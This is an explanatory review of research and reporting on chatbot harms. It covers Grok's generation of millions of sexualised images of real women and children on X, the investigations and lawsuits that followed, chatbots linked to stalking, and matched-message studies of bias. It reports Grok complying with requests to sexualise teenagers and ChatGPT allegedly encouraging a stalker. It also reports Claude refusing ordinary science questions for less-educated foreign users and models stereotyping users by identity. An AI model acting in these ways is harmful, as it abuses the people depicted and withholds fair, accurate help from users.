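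CCDH also checked every flagged image of a child by hand. This should have removed most false alarms but couldn't recover images that the model had missed, so 23,000 may be too low. The group counted only people who were clearly under 18, which would leave out some older teenagers. Its figure also excludes roughly 9,900 cartoon-style images of children.

The definition of "sexualised" matters most in interpreting the estimate. An ordinary bikini was enough for an image to count, although Red Hot Cyber calls the three million images "sexually explicit". CCDH also didn't examine the original photos or the requests, so, as The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualised images* notes, it couldn't tell how many images were edits of existing photos, whether the originals were already sexualised, or whether the people shown had consented. Some users were probably altering pictures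 of themselves, and others may have generated images of people who don't exist. The number of people abused could be far smaller than the estimated three million images, since one woman might appear in dozens of them.

The estimate by Conger and colleagues supports the scale of CCDH's. They had two AI models classify 525,000 images, checked some of the results by hand and estimated that there were 1.8 million sexualised images of women. The Independent gives CCDH's figure for women as almost two million, so much of the difference between 1.8 million and CCDH's total of three million seems to come from whom each group counted.

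### Who was in the pictures

Bouchaud's separate sample of 20,000 images came from requests by about 8,500 users. People appeared in 94% of the images. Of the images of people in minimal attire, 81% showed people who presented as women. This is partly because users asked for pictures of women more often, since women appeared in 74% of all the images with people. But the percentages together imply that images of women were also more likely to be revealing, with about 60% showing them in minimal attire, compared with about 40% of the other images of people.

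Google's Gemini labelled 2% of the images as showing someone aged 18 or younger, mostly not in minimal attire. Bouchaud checked these images by hand and found 30 of girls or young women in minimal attire, or 0.15% of the sample. That is less than a third of CCDH's rate for sexualised images of children. The gap is probably too large to be due to chance, but most of Bouchaud's sample dates from before the surge, and CCDH's definition also covered sexual poses.

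In some cases, teenagers, nearly all of them girls, had posted pictures of themselves and asked Grok for harmless images, such as one of themselves as a ballerina. Men then replied asking Grok to sexualise or humiliate the teenagers, and it complied. Only 30% of the profile pictures of users who asked for images showed a face, and about 83% of the users with those pictures appeared to be male.

The later study by Fontana and colleagues comes closer to measuring abuse, because it examined the request as well as the image. A model flagged 2,643 of about 50,000 conversations as requests for sexualised images of real people that Grok had fulfilled. After human annotation, the researchers put the number at about 1,500. The gap shows how often a model can misjudge this kind of image. Even a human reader can't always tell from a public conversation whether the person pictured consented.

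Women and girls were again the main targets, with 80.9% of the people targeted presenting as feminine. Private individuals made up 22.7%, slightly fewer than celebrities (23.9%) or content creators (25.1%). Bouchaud had found public figures in only 6% of images, but that figure covered every kind of picture, and Gemini probably recognised only the best-known faces.

### Effects on the people depicted

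Most research on the effects of such images predates the ones Grok made. Fontana and colleagues cite a 2021 study by McGlynn and colleagues, who interviewed 75 people about image-based sexual abuse (making or sharing nude or sexual images of someone without their consent). The harms included immediate distress, isolation, a rupture in people's social lives and a feeling that their existence was under threat. People who agree to such an interview may have suffered more than most victims, and many cases of image-based abuse involve real photos rather than generated ones.

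The journalist Samantha Smith told the BBC in January 2026 that Grok's image of her looked like her and felt as violating as if someone had posted an actual nude or bikini photo. Conger and colleagues quote another woman, who demanded that Grok delete a picture of her and wrote, "I didn't give you my permission". Neither woman had asked Grok for an image. Their accounts show what the harm can be like, but finding out how many people suffer lasting effects would require a survey of those depicted.

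Public posting adds to the harm because friends, employers and strangers can see the image before the woman knows about it. She can at least find and report it, unlike an image someone keeps on his phone, but reporting may achieve little. Fontana and colleagues describe a 2024 test in which researchers reported sexual images on X as non-consensual, and X removed none of them within three weeks. X quickly removed images they reported for breach of copyright instead. Copyright is of little help to a woman if somebody else took the photo, because the photographer usually owns it.

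### What X changed

X limited image generation through Grok's account to paying users on 9 January. On 14 January it announced that Grok would no longer edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for paying users (Gilmour, 2026, *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month, according to research*). On 15 January, 29 of the 101 images of children in CCDH's sample were still publicly accessible in posts on X.

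AI Forensics' *Grok Unleashed Updated* criticises the first restriction for charging for the feature instead of removing it. Verified users made 22% of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. The restrictions still had an effect, as the share of Grok's images showing people in minimal attire fell from about half to below 10% by 13–14 January, according to AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026). This is a fairer measure of the improvement than comparing CCDH's 65% with the 3% found by Fontana and colleagues, who used a much narrower definition.

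The 3% of conversations that Fontana and colleagues identified as abusive still amounts to about 40 a day over 37 days, and they had collected only a sample of Grok's public activity. Grok's own website and app could also produce far more explicit images than its account on X. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reported in June 2026 that Grok was still hosting such images.

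### Investigations and lawsuits

Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater (Ofcom, 2026). In February and March, Ofcom planned to test X and Grok with its own accounts and devices, according to Digital Policy Alert.

Ofcom had less legal power over Grok than over X. The UK's Online Safety Act covers illegal content that users share with one another or find through a search service. Ofcom said in February that it therefore couldn't investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images, though it was considering whether xAI had broken separate rules on age checks for pornography. Posting the images publicly did more damage but brought them under the Act. Since 6 February, a separate UK law has made it a crime to create or request an intimate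 image of someone without their consent.

Ofcom had made no finding by its latest update, on 14 October. Its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) states that the regulator had narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and was still gathering evidence. Ofcom had also discovered that unverified accounts could access some age-restricted pornography on X, a problem not directly related to the reports about Grok. X fixed this, and Ofcom set aside its assessment of the duties to protect children without deciding whether X had broken them. If Ofcom concludes that X probably broke the remaining duties, it must issue a provisional decision and let X respond before making a final one.

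Some other authorities moved faster. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok in January and restored access within weeks. The European Commission opened an investigation on 26 January, and in June Canada's privacy commissioner found that Grok's image generation had broken Canadian privacy law. By early March Irish police had 244 investigations open, about half of them into child sexual abuse material. An open investigation doesn't establish a crime, but it shows that police thought a particular case was worth pursuing, which an estimate from a sample of images can't show.

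Some of the people depicted have sued. Ashley St. Clair, who has a child with Musk, sued xAI in New York in January over sexualised images of her, one of which she said was made from a photo of her as a child. In March three teenagers from Tennessee sued over images that a Grok user had allegedly made from their photos without their knowledge. The British MP Jess Asato sued in June for misuse of private information. Causation should be easier to prove here than in the suicide cases, because Grok produced the images. The courts will still have to decide how far the company is responsible for what a user requested.

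### The EU ban on nudification apps

A "nudification" app turns an ordinary photo into a nude or sexual one. An amendment to the EU's AI Act that took effect on 2 December 2026 bans AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Providers may not offer an AI system in the EU unless it has adequate technical safeguards against producing such material (Kitson, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026). Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

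The ban applies to the AI system itself, unlike the duties that Ofcom is enforcing against X, so it can cover a private app whose images nobody posts. But it may not cover much of what Grok produced in January. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the wording, which for adults covers realistic images of an identifiable person's "intimate parts" or of that person in "sexually explicit activities" without explicit consent. Read literally, that excludes an image in which Grok has put a woman in an ordinary bikini, although CCDH would count the image as sexualised and the woman may feel violated by it. Regulators and courts will have to decide whether the ban covers images with transparent clothing or sexual poses.

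It is too early to measure the EU ban's effect. One reason for caution is a 2026 study, cited by Fontana and colleagues, of three forums where people make sexual fakes. Activity there didn't fall after the United States introduced a new law against such images. The EU ban may work better on products like Grok than on tools that people run on their own computers, because a mainstream company with European revenue has more to lose than an anonymous forum user.

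### Chatbots and the stalking of women

A chatbot can also help someone harass a woman offline, but few such cases have reached the courts. James Florence, a Massachusetts man, pleaded guilty in 2025 to cyberstalking a university professor. His harassment included using chatbots that impersonated her and invited strangers to her home. He already meant to harm her and had begun harassing her before he used a chatbot.

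In other cases, the chatbot is accused of encouraging the stalker. In December 2025 a federal grand jury in Pennsylvania indicted Brett Dadig for stalking and threatening at least 11 women. According to the indictment, he called ChatGPT his therapist and best friend and said it had urged him to keep posting and to ignore his critics. This is weaker evidence than a full chat log because it is largely Dadig's own account of what ChatGPT wrote, and he had an obvious interest in believing that it approved of him.

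TechCrunch reported that a woman sued OpenAI in California in April 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced her former partner's delusions while he stalked her and that the company had ignored her warnings about him. Her claims remain untested, but if she can prove that she warned OpenAI, the company will find it harder to argue that it couldn't have known she was in danger.

These three cases are weak evidence of how common the problem is. The US Bureau of Justice Statistics estimated that 3.4 million Americans aged 16 or over were stalked in 2019, before today's chatbots existed, so a handful of court files would not show a modest effect of chatbots on stalking. Prosecutors can also usually prove stalking from the messages a victim received, without looking at what the stalker asked a chatbot. Police could learn more by recording chatbot use whenever they lawfully search a stalking suspect's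 devices, and by noting whether the chatbot discouraged him, helped him or told him that the victim would eventually change her mind.

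## The same message from a different person: race, sex, dialect and disability

Matched-message tests change only the apparent sender of a request, so they can detect whether a chatbot gives a Jewish user worse advice about a rash, for example. Grok's antisemitic posts show what a chatbot wrote about Jewish people, but not whether it would advise them differently. The results of matched-message tests depend heavily on what researchers measure. Recent models offer crisis help about equally to everyone, but some are much more likely to attribute an immigrant's distress to being an immigrant than a white person's distress to being white.

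### One message, two senders

Goel, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *CompAIssionate Other*, sent a chatbot the same post twice, once with "I'm White" at the top and once with "I'm an immigrant". The writer of the post was recovering from surgery, had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapist, and was worried about rent and their relationship. The first reply mentioned the surgery, depression, relationship difficulties and "financial worries". The second was nearly identical, except that "your immigration status" replaced the financial worries, although the writer had mentioned no trouble with immigration.

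One pair proves little, so Goel and colleagues used hundreds of posts and gave each one nine marginalised identities, such as Black, trans and disabled, and four majority ones (straight, cisgender, White and Christian). For each post, they compared how often the replies blamed the writer's distress on the identity, then averaged over all n posts:

average gap = (1/n) × Σ (share after marginalised identities − share after majority identities)

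Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash was tested on 654 Reddit posts by people with suicidal thoughts, with nine versions of each post giving the writer a marginalised identity and four giving a majority identity. It blamed the identity in 4.6% of replies to the marginalised versions and 0.5% of replies to the majority versions, an average gap of 4.1 percentage points. Most posts had no gap, but a post would have a gap of 22 points if the chatbot blamed the identity in its replies to two of the nine marginalised versions and none of the four majority versions.

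Researchers have to keep the rest of the message the same because people from different groups write about different things. If immigrants often mentioned visa problems, replies to them would mention visas more often even if the chatbot gave everyone the same reply to the same message.

### Dialect, education and race: the findings of 2024

Linguists have used a similar method since 1960, playing recordings in two languages or dialects and asking listeners what each speaker is like. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, adapted it for 12 language models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They compared texts in African American English with texts in standard American English, without ever mentioning race. One text began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its counterpart began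 "I am so happy".

When researchers asked GPT-4 directly about African Americans, its strongest associations were the words "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". For speakers of African American English, the words were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". The models also matched speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs and, in imaginary murder cases, chose the death penalty for them more often. Training with human feedback had improved what the models wrote when someone raised the subject of race, but had not removed the prejudice against the dialect.

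These were judgements about a speaker rather than replies to one, so they are most relevant to an employer who uses a chatbot to sort job applications. They don't show that someone who asks for a recipe in African American English gets a worse recipe.

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put short user biographies in front of 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions, and gave them to GPT-4, Claude Opus and the small model Llama 3 8B. Claude refused to answer 10.9% of the questions when the biography described a foreign user with little education, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. GPT-4 almost never refused anyone. The researchers also found condescending or mocking language in 43.7% of Claude's refusals to less educated users.

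Some of the mockery may have been a misunderstanding, because Claude seems to have sometimes taken the user's biography as a part to play. The biographies were in the first person, such as one by Alexei, a Russian villager who likes fishing and repairing old cars. Claude sometimes replied as if it were the villager, writing "In my village, we do not worry about such complicated money matters". That reply still wouldn't have helped a real villager who wanted to know about inflation, and the misunderstanding can't explain why Claude declined to tell some of these users when ovulation usually occurs.

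The biographies also differed in many ways, including hobbies, grammar and nationality. In a further experiment, the researchers kept the hobbies the same and the language very similar, and changed only education and country. The table shows the percentage of science questions Claude answered correctly. Claude scored 95.6% with no biography.

| User | More educated | Less educated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
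| American | 94.1% | 91.7% | 2.4 points |
| Iranian | 94.8% | 69.3% | 25.5 points |

Having less education lowered Claude's accuracy about ten times as much for Iranian users as for American users. Among users with a good education, being Iranian made no difference. A test that varied one trait at a time could therefore have missed most of the problem. Refusals counted as failures, so part of the drop may reflect refusals rather than wrong answers. GPT-4 showed no significant differences in this experiment, so unequal answers were not inevitable even in 2024.

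*Can AI Relate* (Gabriel, Puri and colleagues, 2024) reports two tests for racial bias with different results, so either side of the argument about race can cite it. For the matched test, the researchers took 11 Reddit posts seeking mental health support and rewrote them to suggest that the writer was a Black or white man or woman. A trained classifier then scored the empathy of the replies. On emotional warmth, scored from 0 (none) to 2 (strong), GPT-4 averaged 1.34 for the Black versions and 1.36 for the white ones. People recruited online to answer the same posts averaged 0.70 and 0.88. The test gives no sign of a large bias in GPT-4, though with only 11 posts it could have missed a small one.

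People usually quote the other test as evidence of bias. The researchers had GPT-4 guess the race of people who had written real Reddit posts, and found that AI replies to apparently Black writers were less empathetic than replies to writers whose race it couldn't guess. The gap is 2–13% in the paper's abstract and 2–15% in its introduction. But this wasn't a matched test, because the posts differed. The 253 posts by apparently Black writers may have been about different problems, or may have been written in a way that invited practical advice instead of sympathy. Replies from other Reddit users to these posts showed a gap of about 11%, which could reflect those differences or a prejudice that people and GPT-4 share.

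The second test still matters for equal service, because Black users who get colder replies are worse off whatever the reason. But it can't show that GPT-4 would have replied more warmly if they had been white.

### Women, typos and medical advice

Patients also differ in how they write. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) changed about 200 patient messages in nine ways, such as swapping the patient's gender, adding typos or extra spaces, or making the tone more dramatic. They left out cases such as ovarian cancer, where sex matters medically, so the changes should not have affected the right advice. Four models answered the messages, including GPT-4 and one built for medicine. The researchers recorded whether each answer advised the patient to manage at home, see a clinician, or have a laboratory test or something similar.

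Since the models' advice varies by chance, the researchers counted only changes beyond those they saw when they resent the original message. On average, rewriting a message changed the advice on whether to manage at home in an extra 7.3% of cases. Dramatic language had the largest effect, at 12.9%. Judged against doctors' answers, the models wrongly switched to home care in about an extra 4% of cases.

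The LLMs' medical advice changed 7 to 9% more often, counting changes in either direction, and switches towards managing at home rose by about 4.6%. MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* mistakenly describes the 7 to 9% as an increase in suggestions to self-manage.

The models changed their advice about whether to see a clinician more often for women than for men, and more often wrongly told women that they didn't need a visit. Removing words such as "she" didn't solve the problem, because the researchers found similar gaps between patients the models guessed were female and those they guessed were male. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025) offers a possible reason. Its researchers located where three models stored a patient's gender internally, and changing it there altered predictions such as the patient's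 risk of depression. A model that infers a patient's sex from her writing style could therefore treat her differently without being told that she is a woman.

Gourabathina and colleagues stress that the models are brittle, and that a given change to a message won't reliably make the advice worse. Overall accuracy on these messages hardly changed, so the models must have avoided about as many mistakes as they added. But a missed appointment can leave a serious illness untreated, which is worse than an afternoon wasted on an unnecessary one. In simulated conversations between a patient and a chatbot, which are closer to how people use these products, the changes also lowered diagnostic accuracy by about 7 percentage points.

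Typos might affect a doctor's judgment too. In *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025), some of the same researchers had 36 medical students judge 800 versions of patient cases and compared their judgments with those of four models. They concluded that gender and tone influenced the models more than they did the students.

That conclusion is less secure than it sounds because the study used mutual information, which measures how well a rater's answer to the original message predicts the answer to the altered one. A rater who gives nearly everyone the same answer gets a low score, however consistent they are. A model that recommends home care in 2% of cases can score at most 0.14 bits, even if it never changes its answer. A student who recommends it in 40% of cases and changes her answer in a fifth of all cases, equally often in each direction, scores about 0.26.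 The models in this study almost never recommended home care, so their low scores on that question may mean only that they were cautious with everyone. The earlier study avoids this problem because it counted changes directly, but it had no human comparison group.

### When a sympathetic reply blames the user's identity

Goel and colleagues ran the largest recent test of replies to people in distress. They sent six models 16 versions of each of 1,307 social media posts, under two sets of instructions, which produced about 250,000 replies. The versions were the original post, one for each of the 13 identities, and two that opened with "I'm a student" or "I'm a teacher". The researchers used GPT-5-nano to classify whether the replies blamed the identity, and one of them agreed with its classification on 49 of 50 examples.

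The models treated marginalised and majority writers almost equally on the usual measures of safety. Phi-4-mini recognised only about half of the suicidal posts and Gemini 3.8 Flash at least 96%, but each model's rate was about the same for both groups. Refusals and crisis referrals were also nearly equal between the groups.

The differences were in how the models explained the distress. The six models together blamed the writer's identity in 1.9% of replies to suicidal Reddit posts when that identity was marginalised, and in 0.2% when it was a majority one. For posts that described loneliness but didn't mention suicide, the figures were 5.8% and 0.3%. Immigrants got these replies most often. Gemini blamed immigration in 14% of its replies to suicidal Reddit posts and in 34% of its replies to a second set of posts about self-harm. At 14%, an immigrant who had five such conversations would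 have a better than even chance of being told this at least once.

Between 15% and 28% of replies to gay, lesbian, bisexual and trans writers referred them to a service for their group, such as the Trevor Project, which supports LGBTQ young people in crisis. Immigrant, disabled and Latino writers were referred to services for their groups less than 3% of the time. But the models also attributed things to LGBTQ writers that they hadn't said. In reply to a post about fear of a husband's reaction, the chatbot wrote of shame about "your emotions" when the writer was straight and shame about "your bisexuality" when she was bisexual.

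Goel and colleagues cite two earlier studies of LGBTQ users that found different failings. Ma and colleagues (2024) found that chatbots had a limited grasp of these users' experiences and needs. Callihoo and colleagues (2026) found that replies made more unsupported assumptions when the user mentioned an LGBTQ identity, although they were about as complete and supportive as when the user didn't. A chatbot can do both, for example by assuming that a gay man's problem must be homophobia and then offering little useful help with it.

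Most of the problem disappeared when the models followed a better protocol, which the researchers had written with clinicians. The models then blamed the writer's identity in less than 1% of replies to marginalised writers and gave crisis resources in at least 93% of replies. They also mentioned the writer's identity less often overall, so some people may have missed a useful referral.

### Advice to autistic users

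In *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026) asked six models for everyday advice, with and without a sentence saying that the user was autistic. They based the questions on 12 stereotypes about autistic people, and each question offered two choices, such as accepting or declining an invitation. They collected 345,000 answers.

Claude 3.5 Haiku advised declining social invitations 74% of the time when the user was autistic and 15.5% when the message didn't mention autism. The researchers divide the difference by the larger of the two figures:

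(74.3 − 15.5) / 74.3 ≈ 0.79

This measure can make small differences look large, since rates of 2% and 1% would give a gap of 0.5. For invitations, the difference is also large in plain percentages. Across the six models, mentioning autism made advice to decline about 2.4 times as likely. Most of the models also became more likely to advise autistic users to avoid dates, confrontations and unfamiliar things.

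The researchers also tested whether the models treated "I am autistic" as if it meant "I am introverted" or "I am obsessive". They did on some questions, but on average the match was weak. The models may simply have become more cautious once the user mentioned a diagnosis. The difference may also be smaller in real advice, because a chatbot that isn't forced to choose can suggest a compromise, such as going for half an hour.

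### When adapting to the user becomes stereotyping

Suppose an autistic woman's colleagues invite her for a drink. She is tired but would like to know them better, so she asks a chatbot whether to go. It tells her to go home and rest.

Autistic people disagree about advice like this. Wohn and colleagues interviewed 11 autistic adults, and one valued the caution because she didn't want a chatbot to push her into burnout. Another called it self-restricting and said, "it's keeping you safe. It's not helping you be you." When a model advised an autistic user against asking someone out, one interviewee was furious and another thought it made sense. Some people found the caution helpful in one situation and patronising in another.

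The case for adapting is that the woman mentioned her autism for a reason. A chatbot that ignored it would give her advice suited to most people, who may recover from a noisy bar more quickly than she does. *Co-Designing AI For Mental Health Support With Young Adults of Color (YOC)* (Jeon, Bunyi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar complaint from 13 Asian, Black and Hispanic Americans aged 18 to 24. Participants thought that generic advice served them badly because it treated problems such as parental pressure or a family's experience of immigration as ordinary troubles of young adulthood.

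The argument against this is that autistic people differ greatly from one another, and the chatbot has been told only that this woman is autistic. If it always advises her to stay at home, she may miss the friendships she was hoping for, and she won't know that it would have told a colleague to go. The same argument applies to an immigrant who is worried about rent. The fact that discrimination harms the mental health of many immigrants doesn't explain why this one is in distress.

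The chatbot could often avoid the choice by asking the woman a question, such as whether evenings like this usually leave her exhausted the next day. Her answer would be far more informative than her diagnosis. Participants in both interview studies wanted something similar. Those in the study by Jeon and colleagues proposed that a chatbot should start by asking about ethnicity and family life, so that it wouldn't have to guess. Several autistic interviewees preferred to describe particular traits instead of giving a label. But questions take time, and someone in a crisis may not want to answer them. Answering also means disclosing more personal information, a risk that the young adults rarely raised.

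This dispute doesn't excuse the worst results, because a science question has the same correct answer for an Iranian mechanic as for an American professor, and extra spaces in a message don't make a symptom less serious. For advice and emotional support, a matched-message test can show that the answers differ, but not whether they should. Wohn and colleagues point out that nobody has a large collection of autistic and non-autistic people's own ratings of chatbot advice, which would help show how much difference people want.

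### Are newer models fairer?

Goel and colleagues suggest that the gaps in support that earlier studies found may have shrunk as safety training improved. Their results are encouraging but aren't good evidence of a trend, because the apparent improvement may be due to a change of method. The earlier gap they refer to comes from Gabriel and colleagues, who found it in real posts that differed from one another. In the same team's matched test, GPT-4 already treated Black and white writers about equally in 2024.

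On the newer measure, newer models may even do worse. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.5-9B blamed marginalised identities most often, and both are newer than GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1. A more capable model may pick up more details in a message and draw more connections between them. Hofmann and colleagues also found that making models larger didn't reduce their prejudice against African American English.

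Most of the other results come from models that companies have since replaced, so they may not hold for the chatbots people use now. Researchers could easily check by sending the original questions, biographies and patient messages to each new version of the same company's chatbot.

### From unequal answers to unequal lives

These tests measure what chatbots write, and none followed users to see whether the people who got worse answers ended up sicker, lonelier or less well informed. The harm depends on how many people act on an answer. If rewording a message leads to four more wrong recommendations to stay at home per 100 patients, and a quarter of those patients follow the advice without asking anyone else, one more patient in 100 will miss care they need. If nearly everyone checks with a doctor, the harm will be much smaller. Most of the harm would fall on people without a doctor to ask.

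A clinic could study how much harm a chatbot could do to people who write less well, without putting patients at risk. With patients' consent, it could have the chatbot answer each incoming message twice, once as written and once with the spelling and grammar corrected, while staff replied to the patient as usual. Researchers would then count how many patients turned out to need treatment among those for whom the chatbot recommended a visit only when the message was corrected. Surveys can't settle this question because users rarely see the better answers other people get.

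The tests were also almost entirely in English and mostly about American identities. Even the non-native speakers in the study by Poole-Dayan and colleagues were invented characters writing in English. A chatbot's answers may be less informed in Bengali or Yoruba than in English, and this could affect their quality more than anything a user says about herself. Each language also has its own markers of class, caste, region and religion, and an American list of identities would miss many of them. An Indian surname can suggest a person's caste, for example, so a test for caste bias in Hindi might need to change only the surname.
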